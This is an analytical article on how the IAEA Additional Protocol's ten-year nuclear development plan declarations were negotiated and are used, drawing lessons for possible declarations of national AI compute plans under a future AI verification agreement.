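# Ten-Year Nuclear Development Plans under the Additional Protocol and Declared National AI Compute Plans

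## The ten-year nuclear plan and its possible counterpart for AI computing

In a ten-year plan declaration, a government tells the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what nuclear development it has approved for the coming decade. The IAEA checks that nuclear material and activities stay peaceful. States must make this declaration under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens what a state reports and where inspectors may go. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model text in 1997.

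A state could make a similar declaration for artificial intelligence, telling a verifier (whichever body or state checks that the parties keep an AI agreement) how much AI computing capacity it expects companies and public agencies to build on its territory. Such a compute plan declaration is hypothetical, and whether it would help a verifier is an open question. The nuclear version, now almost thirty years old, is a natural place to look for an answer.

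### What a safeguards agreement checks

Any state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under this agreement, the state accepts checks on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The IAEA has the right and the duty to verify that none of it goes into weapons, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016).

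At the core of this is bookkeeping. For each accounting area in a plant, the state reports what was there at the start, what came in and what went out. Every so often the operator stops and counts. Two sums follow:

- book inventory = opening inventory + increases − decreases
- material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. The books show 520. If the count finds 518, two kilograms are unaccounted for. Plants that handle powders and liquids expect some gap because processing and measurement are imperfect, but a gap too large to result from those causes may mean loss, theft or diversion, and someone has to explain it. To supplement the bookkeeping, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400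 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

These measures work on material that the state has declared, and they are a poor way to find material it has left out, as Iraq showed. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and received inspectors, but in 1991, after the Gulf War, the world learned that it had also been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, point out that some of the work went on at inspected facilities, in buildings next to the ones the inspectors were visiting.

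The inspectors could have done better, but the agreement was more at fault. Under its model text, which is in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), inspectors on a routine inspection had access only to the relevant records and the "strategic points" that the state and the agency had settled in advance. To go further, they needed a special inspection, for which they had to consult the state and get its agreement. The IAEA had few grounds for requesting one because it received very little information about the rest of the country.

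### The Additional Protocol and its one forward-looking clause

The IAEA could fix some weaknesses in its safeguards without a new treaty. In 1992, for example, it changed the rules on design information, the technical details of a nuclear facility, so that a state must now start supplying them when it decides to build. Other fixes required more legal authority, which the Additional Protocol provides.

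The Protocol gives inspectors additional access, called complementary access. They may go to any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or with as little as two hours' when they are already inspecting there. They may also visit mines, and they may take environmental samples at locations they choose, although a state that cannot let them into such a location may offer an alternative. The IAEA uses complementary access selectively. Under the Protocol, the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what a state has declared.

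The other part is information about the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of activities that runs from uranium mining through enrichment and reactors to reprocessing and waste. Under Article 2.a a state declares:

- fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, if the government funds, authorises or controls it
- every building on every nuclear site, with a map
- the scale of operations wherever someone makes certain specialised nuclear equipment
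- uranium mines, and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium
- larger holdings of raw uranium and thorium, and some of the trade in them
- material exempt from safeguards, and certain wastes no longer under them
- exports of specialised equipment and materials
- operating details of facilities, where the agency asks and the state agrees
- its plans for the next ten years

The last item, Article 2.a.(x), covers a state's "general plans for the succeeding ten-year period" that are "relevant to the development of the nuclear fuel cycle", including planned research, "when approved by the appropriate authorities". The state must submit the first version within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force and an update by 15 May each year after that, even if only to report that nothing has changed.

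Almost everything else on the list describes something that exists or has already happened. A state must give 180 days' notice before it processes certain wastes further, and an export report may include an expected shipment date, but these exceptions concern specific, near-term acts with material or equipment that somebody already has. States also provide design information before a facility exists, but only after the decision to build it. Only the ten-year plan covers the next ten years, and some of what it describes will never exist.

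A ten-year plan is an odd thing to verify because, unlike a declaration that a mine is open, it can't be checked against what exists on the day the state sends it. A state that declares four reactors and builds only two has not lied, since it may have run out of money or changed government. The declaration is false only if the authorities had not approved those plans when the state sent it, or had approved others that it left out. Because the clause covers only approved plans, it excludes a ministry's draft or a minister's ambition, and a government that has approved no plans has none to declare.

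The plan also does not give inspectors access to any location by itself. Article 5, which lists the places inspectors may enter, cites most of the other declarations by number but omits 2.a.(x). However, the IAEA may ask a state to amplify or clarify anything it has declared under Article 2, and it may seek access to certain locations to resolve an inconsistency in those declarations. A plan that conflicts with other evidence could therefore help inspectors gain access to a site. According to the IAEA, its analysts mainly use the plans to judge a state's present activities in the context of where the state is heading.

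According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Of the 144, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six, identifiable from the state-by-state list in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), are India and the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom.

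The five nuclear-weapon states were free to choose which of the Protocol's measures to accept. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that the United States accepted all of them, with an exclusion for national security, while China and Russia accepted only those that bear on their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. This matters for applying the model to AI. The United States and China would be the most important parties to an AI agreement because they hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, and the nuclear duties were optional for both.

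### AI compute, and why people state it in gigawatts

AI compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a large model requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which developers perform on specialised chips. These include graphics processing units, mostly from the American company Nvidia, and similar designs from Google, Amazon, Huawei and others. Data centers house thousands of these chips and supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another.

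The size of a training run is a simple product:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak achieved × time

A 90-day training run on 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations if it achieved 40% of the chips' peak speed. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶.

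The same cluster can be described by its appetite for electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and perhaps twice that once one adds its share of the servers, network and cooling. So 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, and a one-gigawatt site could run some 700,000. (A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor.)

Companies and governments often state computing capacity in gigawatts because electricity is hard to get, and developers must secure a grid connection or build their own generators long before they know exactly which chips they will install. Outsiders can also observe power capacity more easily than chips, since substations and cooling equipment stand in the open. But a gigawatt is not a fixed amount of computing, because each generation of chips performs more operations per watt. A plan to add two gigawatts by 2032 therefore leaves the number of operations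 per second quite uncertain, and that number determines which models someone could train there.

Private companies build most AI computing capacity. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle are among the largest builders, alongside specialist firms that rent out chips, and many AI developers rent capacity in data centers owned by others. Governments run some large machines, subsidise others, grant permits and publish national capacity targets, but they mostly do not decide what gets built. Ownership also crosses borders easily. For example, an American company may own chips in a Gulf state and rent them to a developer in a third country. Countries making declarations would need a rule for whose plan should include those chips. The simplest rule, though not the only one, is to include them in the plan of the country where they are located.

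### What a verifier might want with a plan

No agreement between states currently limits AI compute, so we can only guess what one would contain. It might cap the number of operations in any one training run, or the total computing capacity in a country or at a site. It might instead set no cap and require that large clusters be open to inspection.

Under any of these, a verifier has reasons to care about capacity that does not exist yet. If the limit is on single training runs, the verifier would watch the sites large enough to break it, and it helps to know about them before the chips arrive. If the limit is on a national total, a state just below it with several gigawatts under construction is in a different position from one that has stopped building. Inspectors also need to prepare. The IAEA asks for early design information partly so that it can plan its budget and work, and a body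 that had to install monitoring equipment in data centers would presumably want such information for the same reason.

A plan might also help expose what a state has left out. If a state declares that it expects five gigawatts of AI data centers by 2030 and satellite images show eight under construction, the verifier can ask its government about the extra three gigawatts. If the images showed only three under construction, the verifier would have much less to ask about, because building projects often run late. In nuclear safeguards, comparing a state's declarations with one another or with outside information is called consistency analysis. It is the main way a statement of intentions could become useful to inspectors.

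A state could meet its duty to declare a compute plan with a statement that no observation would ever contradict. Many governments already publish national AI strategies that describe expanding computing capacity in line with economic need. If a state copied such a description into its declaration, a verifier would learn nothing that wasn't already in the newspapers. A reasonable test of a declaration's value is whether a verifier could ever find it wrong, or use it to find that something else is wrong.

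The ownership of AI compute makes the test harder to pass. Article 2.a.(x) depends on approval by the authorities, and nuclear plans usually have such an authority, often the energy ministry. A data center may need a building permit from a town, a contract with a utility and a decision by a company's board, but none of these is a national plan. If negotiators copied the nuclear clause word for word, an honest government might have very little to declare while companies were building gigawatts of data center capacity in its territory. A useful clause would probably have to cover what companies intend to build, but companies treat these plans as commercial secrets and change them often.

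As of December 2026, no state is known to owe a declaration of this kind to any international body, so there is no record of compute declarations to examine. Nuclear declarations exist, but hardly anyone outside the IAEA and the governments concerned can read them. The agency's 1965 safeguards rules already barred it from sharing what it learned from inspections, with a few narrow exceptions. A one-page summary of the Additional Protocol, published by the US Department of Energy in 2021, lists protecting confidential state information among the IAEA's obligations. A state may publish its own plan, and one plan, Iran's from 2016, was leaked to the press.

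Most of the evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers can study the negotiating record, the agency's instructions to states, and the remarks of people who have handled declarations. They can also study comparable rules in other fields and compare public forecasts with what was later built. Outsiders cannot determine how often, if ever, a ten-year plan has led an inspector to something the state was hiding.

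## How the ten-year clause was negotiated

The ten-year clause began as a broader request. In late 1995 the Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, wanted to know a state's plans for its whole fuel cycle, including where it meant to build. By April 1997 the request no longer covered building locations, most plans by private companies, or any plan the authorities had not yet approved.

Much of what outsiders know about the negotiation comes from Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), who worked through the negotiators' papers and meeting records for the second volume of the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*. The US government paid for the review, but it covers the positions of many governments. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on a legal blog, therefore rates it above histories that give only one party's view. The blogger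 had read only part of the review and thought it supported their side in a legal dispute. A drafting history can show what negotiators wanted and what they gave up to reach agreement, but not how states have filled in the declaration since.

The Secretariat gave the Board of Governors a draft protocol in December 1995, revised it in February 1996 and submitted a formal text in May. In June the Board set up Committee 24 to turn that text into a model agreement. Sixty-one states attended each of its first three sessions, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), and the committee finished at its fourth session, nine months after it started. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory, attributes this speed to the Secretariat's fairly complete draft. The plans clause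 was in that draft from the beginning, so no state had to press for its inclusion.

| Version | Whose plans | How far ahead | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1, late 1995 | The "national" fuel cycle and research | No limit | Plans, with locations when known |
| Draft 2, February 1996 | Activities the state owns, funds or authorises, or otherwise knows about | No limit | Plans, with locations when known |
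| Draft 3, May 1996 | Activities the state owns, funds or authorises | No limit | Plans, with locations when known |
| Final text, April 1997 | Plans that the "appropriate authorities" have approved | Ten years | "General plans", with no mention of locations |

### How private plans dropped out

Draft 1 did not specify whose plans a government had to report. In a country where companies build reactors and run laboratories, it was unclear whether this included the companies' plans.

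Germany raised the problem when the Board discussed the draft in December 1995. Its objection was to a different clause, on current research that uses no nuclear material, but it applies equally to plans. Germany said that many separate bodies in industry and science, rather than a central authority, planned and funded such activities. Most of these activities did not have to be registered or licensed. Germany wanted to know which data a state had to supply in every case, and which only if it already had them.

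Under Draft 2's rule for plans, a state would report the activities it owned, funded or authorised, plus any others that came to its knowledge. The natural reading is that a government would not have had to look for private plans, but would have had to report any it knew about.

Three months later the Secretariat removed the second part, so Draft 3 covered only what the state owned, funded or authorised. Rosenthal and colleagues found that no later draft restored the second part. The Secretariat's explanatory notes, in the same document as Draft 3, still include planned research "otherwise coming to the knowledge of" the state, so the Secretariat may have made the cut in a hurry.

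A company designing a pilot enrichment plant might have told the energy ministry about it but have no public money and not yet have applied for a licence. The government would have had to declare this project under Draft 2 but not under Draft 3. Draft 3 still covered a private power reactor with a state licence, because the state had authorised it. The cut therefore mostly affected early projects that had not yet sought permission. A declaration of plans adds the most at that stage, because design information comes only later.

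The committee treated private research more carefully than private plans. Draft 3 still required states to report private research on enrichment, reprocessing and waste treatment. Japan objected that governments usually could not get this information from companies and could not guarantee its accuracy. In October 1996 Germany argued that automatic reporting should cover only activities "carried out or planned with Government involvement". The United States and most other speakers opposed moving private research out of the main list of duties. The chairman moved it anyway, into a separate paragraph under which a state "shall make every reasonable effort" to report it. By January 1997 nobody objected to the move, but Mexico complained that the new wording was imprecise and might create loopholes. The chairman and the United Kingdom insisted it was a serious obligation.

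The committee could have used the same wording for private plans. Rosenthal and colleagues report no further discussion of private activity under the plans clause, and they conclude that the Protocol leaves out private plans for the fuel cycle. A government must therefore make a reasonable effort to find out about and report enrichment research that a company is doing today, but it need not report a company's plan to start such research next year unless the work appears in a plan that the authorities have approved. Anyone drafting a similar clause for AI computing, which is mostly in private hands, would probably do better to start from the research paragraph.

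Some states had asked for a much larger exemption. Germany proposed making the reporting duties subject to each state's laws, and Belgium suggested similar wording. The Secretariat replied that this would let states make the Protocol useless through their own legislation. The committee rejected any general exemption and kept the duties firm, partly by narrowing what they covered. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the states pressing for a general exemption were mainly worried about private research, and little support for one remained once the chairman had moved private research to its own paragraph.

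### What the Secretariat wanted the plans for

Annex II of the formal text of May 1996 (GOV/2863) explained each item of information. The Secretariat gave two main reasons for wanting plans. They would help the agency with its own long-term planning, and they would provide more assurance that a state's present programme and research were "generally consistent" with its stated future direction.

The second reason matches the agency's main use of the plans today, which is to judge a state's present activities. Suppose a state plans to run four reactors on imported fuel for the next decade and mentions no enrichment. If it also declares a laboratory that develops centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, the agency has a reason to ask what the centrifuges are for. The state may have a good answer, but the agency would not know to ask without both declarations.

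How much this tells the agency depends on what a missing item means. If a plan omits enrichment, that could be because the state does not want it, because the plan stops after five years, or because someone else in the country is working on it. The Secretariat's notes addressed this by asking states to report any limits on what they had supplied, "including the planning horizon (e.g., 5 years, 10 years, etc.)". They also invited states to add other planned activities that they considered relevant. I think of these requests as the most useful part of the notes, since

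 they would have let an analyst tell a short plan from an empty one.

The notes stated that the protocol did not provide for "systematic verification" of the declarations. If declarations were inconsistent with each other or with other information, the agency would first consult the state, and would then need a chance to confirm the state's explanation, if necessary by a visit. The Secretariat had therefore offered a limit similar to the one in the final Protocol before the committee met, rather than conceding it to reluctant states during the negotiations.

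Draft 3 also left planned sites off the list of declared locations open to inspectors, even though the plans clause still called for their locations. Inspectors could have asked to take environmental samples at a planned site, as they could almost anywhere. The Secretariat apparently wanted the locations for its analysts, not to give inspectors a new right of entry.

### From specific plans to general ones

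Germany proposed deleting the clause in written comments after the committee's first session in July 1996, and Brazil proposed the same in October. The Netherlands, Australia, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic urged the committee to keep it. Rosenthal and colleagues do not give either side's reasons. Germany's worry about private industry can only partly explain its position, because Draft 3 had already dropped private plans that the state had not funded or authorised. Thailand had told the Board in March that descriptions of planned research should not violate states' sovereign rights, but it never explained what it meant.

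The clause survived, but its wording changed between October 1996, when the committee was still debating Draft 3, and 3 April 1997, when it agreed on the final text. The final text dropped the locations and added the word "general", the ten-year period and the condition that authorities must have approved the plans. Rosenthal and colleagues discuss the clause in a chapter about legal limits on states' duties, but they do not say there who proposed these changes or why. Their third volume goes through the Protocol article by article.

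Other clauses lost detail too. Draft 3 called for the "description, contents and use" of every building on a nuclear site, while the final text requires a "general description" that includes the building's use. The draft also called for the annual production and capacity of makers of specialised equipment, but the final text requires only the "scale of operations". In their first volume, Rosenthal and colleagues explain that states found common ground only by reducing the new measures' costs and impact. However, the research clause kept its requirement to report locations, unlike the plans clause.

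Locations would have helped quite a lot. If a state names the valley where it plans an enrichment plant, analysts can watch that valley in satellite images and have reason to look into a similar building elsewhere. If the state declares only that it plans another enrichment plant, a suspicious building anywhere in the country might be the planned one. The state would still have to supply design information, so the vague plan would not excuse a secret plant, but it might give the state a plausible explanation for a while.

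The word "general" also makes it less informative to compare a state's plan with its present activities. A centrifuge laboratory is hard to reconcile with a plan for four reactors on imported fuel, but fits easily within a plan to "develop the fuel cycle in line with national needs". The Protocol does not define how general a plan may be, and the agency did not issue its guidelines on the declarations until 2004.

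The ten-year period is the one change that probably helped the agency. Every state declares its plans over the same period, so analysts can compare countries' declarations and don't have to guess where a plan stops. But a state need not declare anything it plans for later, such as a reprocessing plant in year fifteen. Nuclear projects are slow enough for that to matter, though the yearly updates would eventually bring the plant within the ten-year period.

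The approval condition is harder to judge. Draft 3 covered activities that the state owned, funded or authorised, while the final text covers plans that the authorities have approved. If a state-owned utility were drafting a proposal for a reprocessing plant, Draft 3 would arguably have covered it already, but under the final text the state need not declare it until the authorities approve it. But an approval usually leaves a dated decision that others can cite later. The condition may also cover some private projects, if a government includes a company's reactor in an approved national energy plan.

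But a government largely controls when it approves a plan, and the Protocol leaves open which authorities are the "appropriate" ones. (The review misquotes this word as "relevant"; the IAEA's 1997 text has "appropriate".) The plans clause adds most between the approval of a plan and the decision to build. That period is long in a country that publishes a national energy programme years before it orders a reactor. If a government approves a plant and decides to build it on the same day, the ten-year declaration would give the agency almost no extra warning of that plant.

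## What the official guidance asks for and how inspectors use it

The Protocol doesn't define "general plans", so the IAEA's staff had to decide what information they wanted. They published a first set of guidelines in August 1997, three months after the Board approved the Protocol. The current version, *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), took about two years of revision and several rounds of comments from states. It contains a form for each declaration, notes on filling it in, and worked examples from an invented country called Ruritania.

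Only the Protocol binds states, and the guidelines are advice. The IAEA says nearly every state that had sent declarations before 2004 followed the earlier version, but a government can use the right form and still write one vague sentence in it. The guidelines are therefore good evidence of what the agency hopes to receive, but not of how often it receives it.

### The form

The form for ten-year plans is a table with one plan per row. Besides space for comments and for references to other declarations, it has three columns that matter:

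- **Fuel cycle stage.** Reactors, for example, or enrichment, or recovering uranium from ore.
- **Development plans.** A brief statement of what the state intends, with the expected results, any target dates or overall schedule, and the locations.
- **Research plans.** A general description of each project, with its objectives, dates and locations.

An entry should give the agency enough information to understand how the project fits the state's declared programme and "the direction that programme might be taking". If a research project fits neither the current programme nor any planned development, the state should explain why it is doing the work. An analyst would want to ask about such a project, so the explanation could make a follow-up letter unnecessary.

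In the column for development plans, the IAEA asks for locations, which the negotiators had taken out of the clause. A state that leaves them out could reasonably argue that the Protocol requires only general plans.

The IAEA also asks for "all general government and private sector plans approved by the appropriate authorities", although the drafters had dropped most private plans. The request is probably consistent with the drafters' decision, because a private plan still counts only once the authorities have approved it. The IAEA takes "appropriate authorities" to mean government offices with long-range planning responsibilities for the fuel cycle. A permit from the safety regulator might therefore not be enough, since a regulator judges designs and does not plan the country's energy supply. Most approvals for AI data centers are of this narrower kind.

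After the first declaration, a state reports only what is new or different. If nothing has changed, it can send the header of the form with the words "No change". The agency assumes that any earlier entry the update doesn't mention is still valid, so a state can keep a whole plan declared for years by sending "No change" each year. That statement can be false, but an official can write it without asking anyone, and the agency can't tell from the form whether the official asked.

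Updates can also be slow. Each one describes the situation on 31 December and is due the following 15 May. If a government approves an enrichment plant in January 2027, it need not declare the plan until May 2028, sixteen months later. It may, however, send additions at any time.

Later guidance has added to this without replacing it. A practices guide from the IAEA (2016) suggests that a state could also include, early on, the planned capacity, the likely operator, any foreign partners and the licensing process. It says states should report cancelled plans in the next update. Much of its advice is administrative. A ministry usually draws up the plans while a separate safeguards authority sends the declaration, so the IAEA recommends that the safeguards authority write to ministries, licence holders and companies before the May deadline. It adds that states can require this information in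 their regulations or licence conditions.

This guide has no legal force either. The corrections to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998) did not change the clause itself. The IAEA's website still offers the 2004 edition of the guidelines.

### Ruritania changes its plans

Ruritania's first declaration, dated October 2001, has four entries. One covers uranium and thorium exploration and a new uranium mine. Another is a laboratory test of enrichment by laser. The third is a new power station in the west of the country, and the fourth is one more reactor at an existing nuclear site called RBA. By the update of May 2002, the power station has changed:

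| | October 2001 | May 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Three | Two |
| Type | Light-water, no further detail | Advanced boiling-water |
| Size | About 1,200 MW each | 1,300 MW each |
| Total | About 3,600 MW | 2,600 MW |
| Site | Western Ruritania | Calorica, in western Ruritania |
| Construction | No date; final decision due by early 2002 | First unit by February 2005, second a year later |

With this information, the agency can buy satellite images of Calorica before construction starts and later compare the work there with the schedule. It also knows what kind of reactor to prepare for. A boiling-water reactor holds several times as many fuel assemblies as a pressurised-water reactor of similar size, and inspectors have to account for each one.

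The smaller total also cuts the station's uranium needs from about 720 tonnes a year to about 520, since light-water reactors need very roughly 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year for every 1,000 MW. Ruritania is also opening a mine and studying enrichment. If either project grew while the power station shrank, an analyst would have reason to ask where the extra uranium was going. Ruritania might be planning to export it, which would be a good explanation.

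In the update, Ruritania gives no reason for dropping the third reactor and does not name a supplier for the reactors or their fuel. It also does not mention the laser project. Under the agency's rule, this omission means that the project continues as declared, so an analyst who read only the latest update would not know about it.

The Calorica entry is useful because it gives a number, a size, a place and a date, and outsiders can eventually check whether each was right. An entry for AI compute could similarly list two data center campuses of 1,300 MW each, outside a named town, with work on the first to begin by February. But Ruritania supplied these details because the guidelines request them. Under the Protocol alone, it could arguably have written that it plans to expand nuclear power in the west. Negotiators who wanted equally specific entries for data centers would do better to write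 the form's columns into the agreement itself.

### When a plan becomes a facility

A reactor leaves the ten-year plan before it opens. Once the state must give the IAEA design information about the reactor, the state should note this in an update and omit the reactor from later plans. Modified Code 3.1 sets when that requirement begins. It is part of the Subsidiary Arrangements, in which a state and the agency settle the practical details of a safeguards agreement.

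Under the old version of the code, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant might be almost finished. The modified version, which dates from the Board's decision of 1992, has an earlier start and several stages. As the IAEA sets them out in its 2016 guidance for states, the state must provide:

1. preliminary design information, as soon as someone decides to build the facility or to authorise building it, whichever comes first
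2. further information as the design develops
3. a completed questionnaire about the planned design, at least 180 days before construction starts
4. a completed questionnaire about the facility as built, at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives

For the first reactor at Calorica, a February 2005 start would make the third of these due in about August 2004.

The first notice can contain very little detail. The IAEA's example is "two light water reactors, approximately 700 MW each", which is less than Ruritania had already put in its ten-year plan. But the state's duty is now stronger. It has deadlines to meet, and inspectors may visit to check the design, starting before construction.

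The boundary depends on when someone "decides" to build, and the state partly controls that timing. Even the fictional examples are unclear about it. In Ruritania's first declaration, the infrastructure for the extra reactor at RBA is in place and construction will start by the end of the following year. It sounds as if someone has already decided to build the reactor. If so, its design information was due, and the ten-year plan should have recorded the handover.

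The 2016 practices guide uses a second fictional Ruritania, which plans to build three 900 MW pressurised-water reactors, and follows its declarations over several years. In 2010 the government has not yet chosen three candidate sites. In 2012 it names one, Easternia, and reports that it will import the steam generators in 2016. By 2014 the declaration gives construction dates and refers to another declaration, because a Ruritanian factory will make the control rods. The 2015 entry records that the safeguards authority has sent the agency a draft design questionnaire.

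The entries should stop at about this point, because the IAEA explains that they end when a state provides early design information. In the example, however, they continue until 2018, when all three reactors have formal facility status. A state that copied the example would report some things twice, which does no harm. But dropping a project from the plan before sending any design information would be a dangerous mistake, because the agency would then have no current declaration of it.

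All of this would happen faster with data centers. A reactor can spend years in a ten-year plan and several more under construction, while a developer can build a large data center in a year or two. If a compute agreement copied the 180-day notice, those six months might be a large part of the verifier's warning.

### What the IAEA does with the plans

The simplest use is in the agency's own planning. If it knows in 2002 that Ruritania wants to start building two reactors in 2005 and 2006, it can budget for inspectors and equipment and ask the designers to leave room for cameras. A plan that is vague about many things still helps with this if its dates are roughly right.

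Consistency analysis is more demanding. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency has an evaluation group for every state with a safeguards agreement. Besides the declarations, each group draws on inspection results, satellite images, scientific papers and trade data. In one comparison, the agency checks declared stocks of depleted uranium against a directory of radiotherapy centers, because the machines there may contain the metal as shielding.

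Some problems are visible in the plan itself. In the last entry for Easternia, work on the second and third reactors begins in January 2018 and all three are finished the same year, but a power reactor takes more than a year to build. If a real state submitted this plan, the agency would presumably ask it to explain the dates.

Other problems appear only when an analyst compares two declarations. In the 2004 guidelines, Ruritania reports that it exported 55 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite in 2001, in two shipments, to a company called Western Reactor Products in the neighbouring state of Exportania. Suppose that Exportania's ten-year plan lists only light-water reactors, which use water to slow neutrons and don't need graphite in bulk. A graphite reactor can run on natural, unenriched uranium and is a well-known way to make plutonium. Fifty-five tonnes is well short of what such a reactor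 would need, but more shipments may follow, so the agency would want to know what the graphite was for.

The purchase might have an ordinary explanation, such as the company reselling the graphite or a university running an experiment. But without the ten-year plan, the agency would have had a harder time seeing that the purchase was odd, since a country planning a graphite reactor would buy graphite.

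When submitting the American protocol for ratification, Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, argued in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) that the declarations provide "a critical reference base for comparison" with other information and make the early stages of a weapons programme harder to hide. He was describing all the declarations together, so much of that benefit could come from export reports and research declarations, with the ten-year plan adding only a little.

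The plans also feed into acquisition path analysis, in which the agency works out the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. The IAEA gives the example of a state with a declared plant for converting uranium and a declared research reactor. The state could:

1. divert uranium from the conversion plant
2. make it into targets at a secret workshop
3. irradiate the targets in the research reactor, which produces plutonium
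4. separate the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant

The agency then chooses inspections and other measures to detect each step. It does not try to judge whether the state intends to take the route. Plans would matter here mainly as a sign of what the state will be able to do. If this state planned to open a civilian reprocessing plant in six years, it would be training people and buying equipment that could also serve a secret plant, which would make the fourth step easier.

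It is hard to say how much weight the plans carry, but there is a hint that it isn't much. The IAEA's list of what it considers when it assesses a state's technical capabilities for this analysis covers facilities, material, research, technology and trade, but not ten-year plans. The plans appear in a footnote, among the other information that states supply under the Protocol.

The plans at least take little effort to read. The agency was receiving about 2,100 declarations a year under Additional Protocols in 2014, along with some 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports. Roughly 120 Protocols were in force at the time, so one plan or update from each state would have been a small part of what it received. A verifier of AI compute could probably spare the time to read a plan from every party, even if most of them turned out to be useless.

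### Asking questions and getting access

When the IAEA finds something odd in a declaration, it has the right under Article 2.c to ask the state to amplify or clarify what it declared. An amplification adds information, and a clarification settles a question about what the state has already sent. The state answers with a revised line in its declaration. The article sets no deadline, but the IAEA treats 30 days as the standard.

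Article 2.c covers information the state has provided, so it is poorly suited to asking about a plan the state left out. The agency can instead rely on Article 4, which deals with questions about whether declarations are correct and complete. Under Article 4.d, the agency must give the state a chance to clear up the question before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The agency may not draw conclusions until the state has had that chance.

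If the answer is unsatisfactory, the agency may want to see for itself. Here the text of Article 5 matters, because it sorts places into groups with different rules:

- **Article 5.a** covers any place on a nuclear site, declared mines and certain stores of material, and decommissioned facilities. Inspectors may visit sites, mines and stores selectively to check that nothing there is undeclared, without having found an inconsistency first.
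- **Article 5.b** covers places that a state has identified in its declarations on research and equipment manufacturing, or when confirming an import. Inspectors may go there to resolve a question or an inconsistency. A state that can't let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way.
- **Article 5.c** covers any other location the agency specifies, but only for environmental sampling, and again only to resolve a question or an inconsistency.

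A place that appears only in a ten-year plan falls under 5.c. Ruritania's plan shows how much inspectors' access to planned locations can vary. They can already visit the spot where the extra reactor will stand at RBA, because RBA is a nuclear site. They can visit the laser laboratory if Ruritania has also declared it as a research location, which it probably should have, since the project is already under way. They can visit the new mine once Ruritania declares it as a mine. At Calorica, they can only ask to take samples until the design information arrives, and only if they have a question to resolve. They would learn little from sampling an empty field unless someone had already been handling uranium there. The agency could also seek a special inspection under the safeguards agreement, but it has rarely carried one out.

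In Exportania the agency has a better option, which is to ask the government to confirm the graphite import. The government has 60 days to reply. The IAEA wants such replies to be specific enough to support a request for access, so this one should include the address where the graphite is. That address then falls under 5.b, and if Exportania can't explain how the graphite fits its plans, inspectors can ask to visit.

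The ten-year plan gives the agency grounds to ask questions, and the import record helps it identify a location to follow up on. A compute plan declaration would probably need a similar record alongside it, such as a register of large chip shipments with delivery addresses. Without one, a verifier could notice that a country was buying far more chips than its declared data centers could hold, but not know which building to ask about.

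## What is known about the plans states have submitted

The IAEA can do all this only if states fill in the form properly, and outsiders have few ways to check whether they do. The Protocol allows ten-year plans to be vague, but there is only weak public evidence that most of them are. Besides the wording of the clause, that evidence consists mainly of a remark by the IAEA that the information "may be very limited and basic" and one unexplained complaint in a survey of twenty states. The evidence that states send detailed plans is no better, so neither generalisation is justified.

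### Confidentiality, and one declaration that got out

The people who have read many of these plans are mostly forbidden to describe them. In Britain, companies send their plans to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which compiles a national declaration. According to the *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations pursuant to article 2* (2025), ONR would commit an offence by disclosing what it receives, except in a few circumstances set out in law.

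A draft of the first American declaration under the Additional Protocol became public in 2009, giving a rare look at such a document. President Obama sent it to Congress, which ordered it printed as U.S. Congress' *The List of Sites, Locations, Facilities, and Activities Declared* (2009). His covering letter said that the IAEA classified the contents as "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", while the United States considered them sensitive but unclassified. The Government Printing Office (GPO) then put all 266 pages online and took them down after some controversy, but copies had already spread. The GPO's inspector general found no wrongdoing by the printers, because whoever orders a document has to tell them if it is restricted.

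Publishing the U.S. list of declared nuclear facilities seems to have done little harm. IPFM's *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017), a post by a group of independent nuclear experts, quotes a finding by Congress's auditors, who were told by officials from three government bodies that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. But the agencies had checked the list beforehand for anything of direct national security significance, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if other states published theirs. The finding also does not cover commercial harm. IPFM wants every state to let the IAEA publish its list, and points out that the other nuclear-weapon states have not made theirs public.

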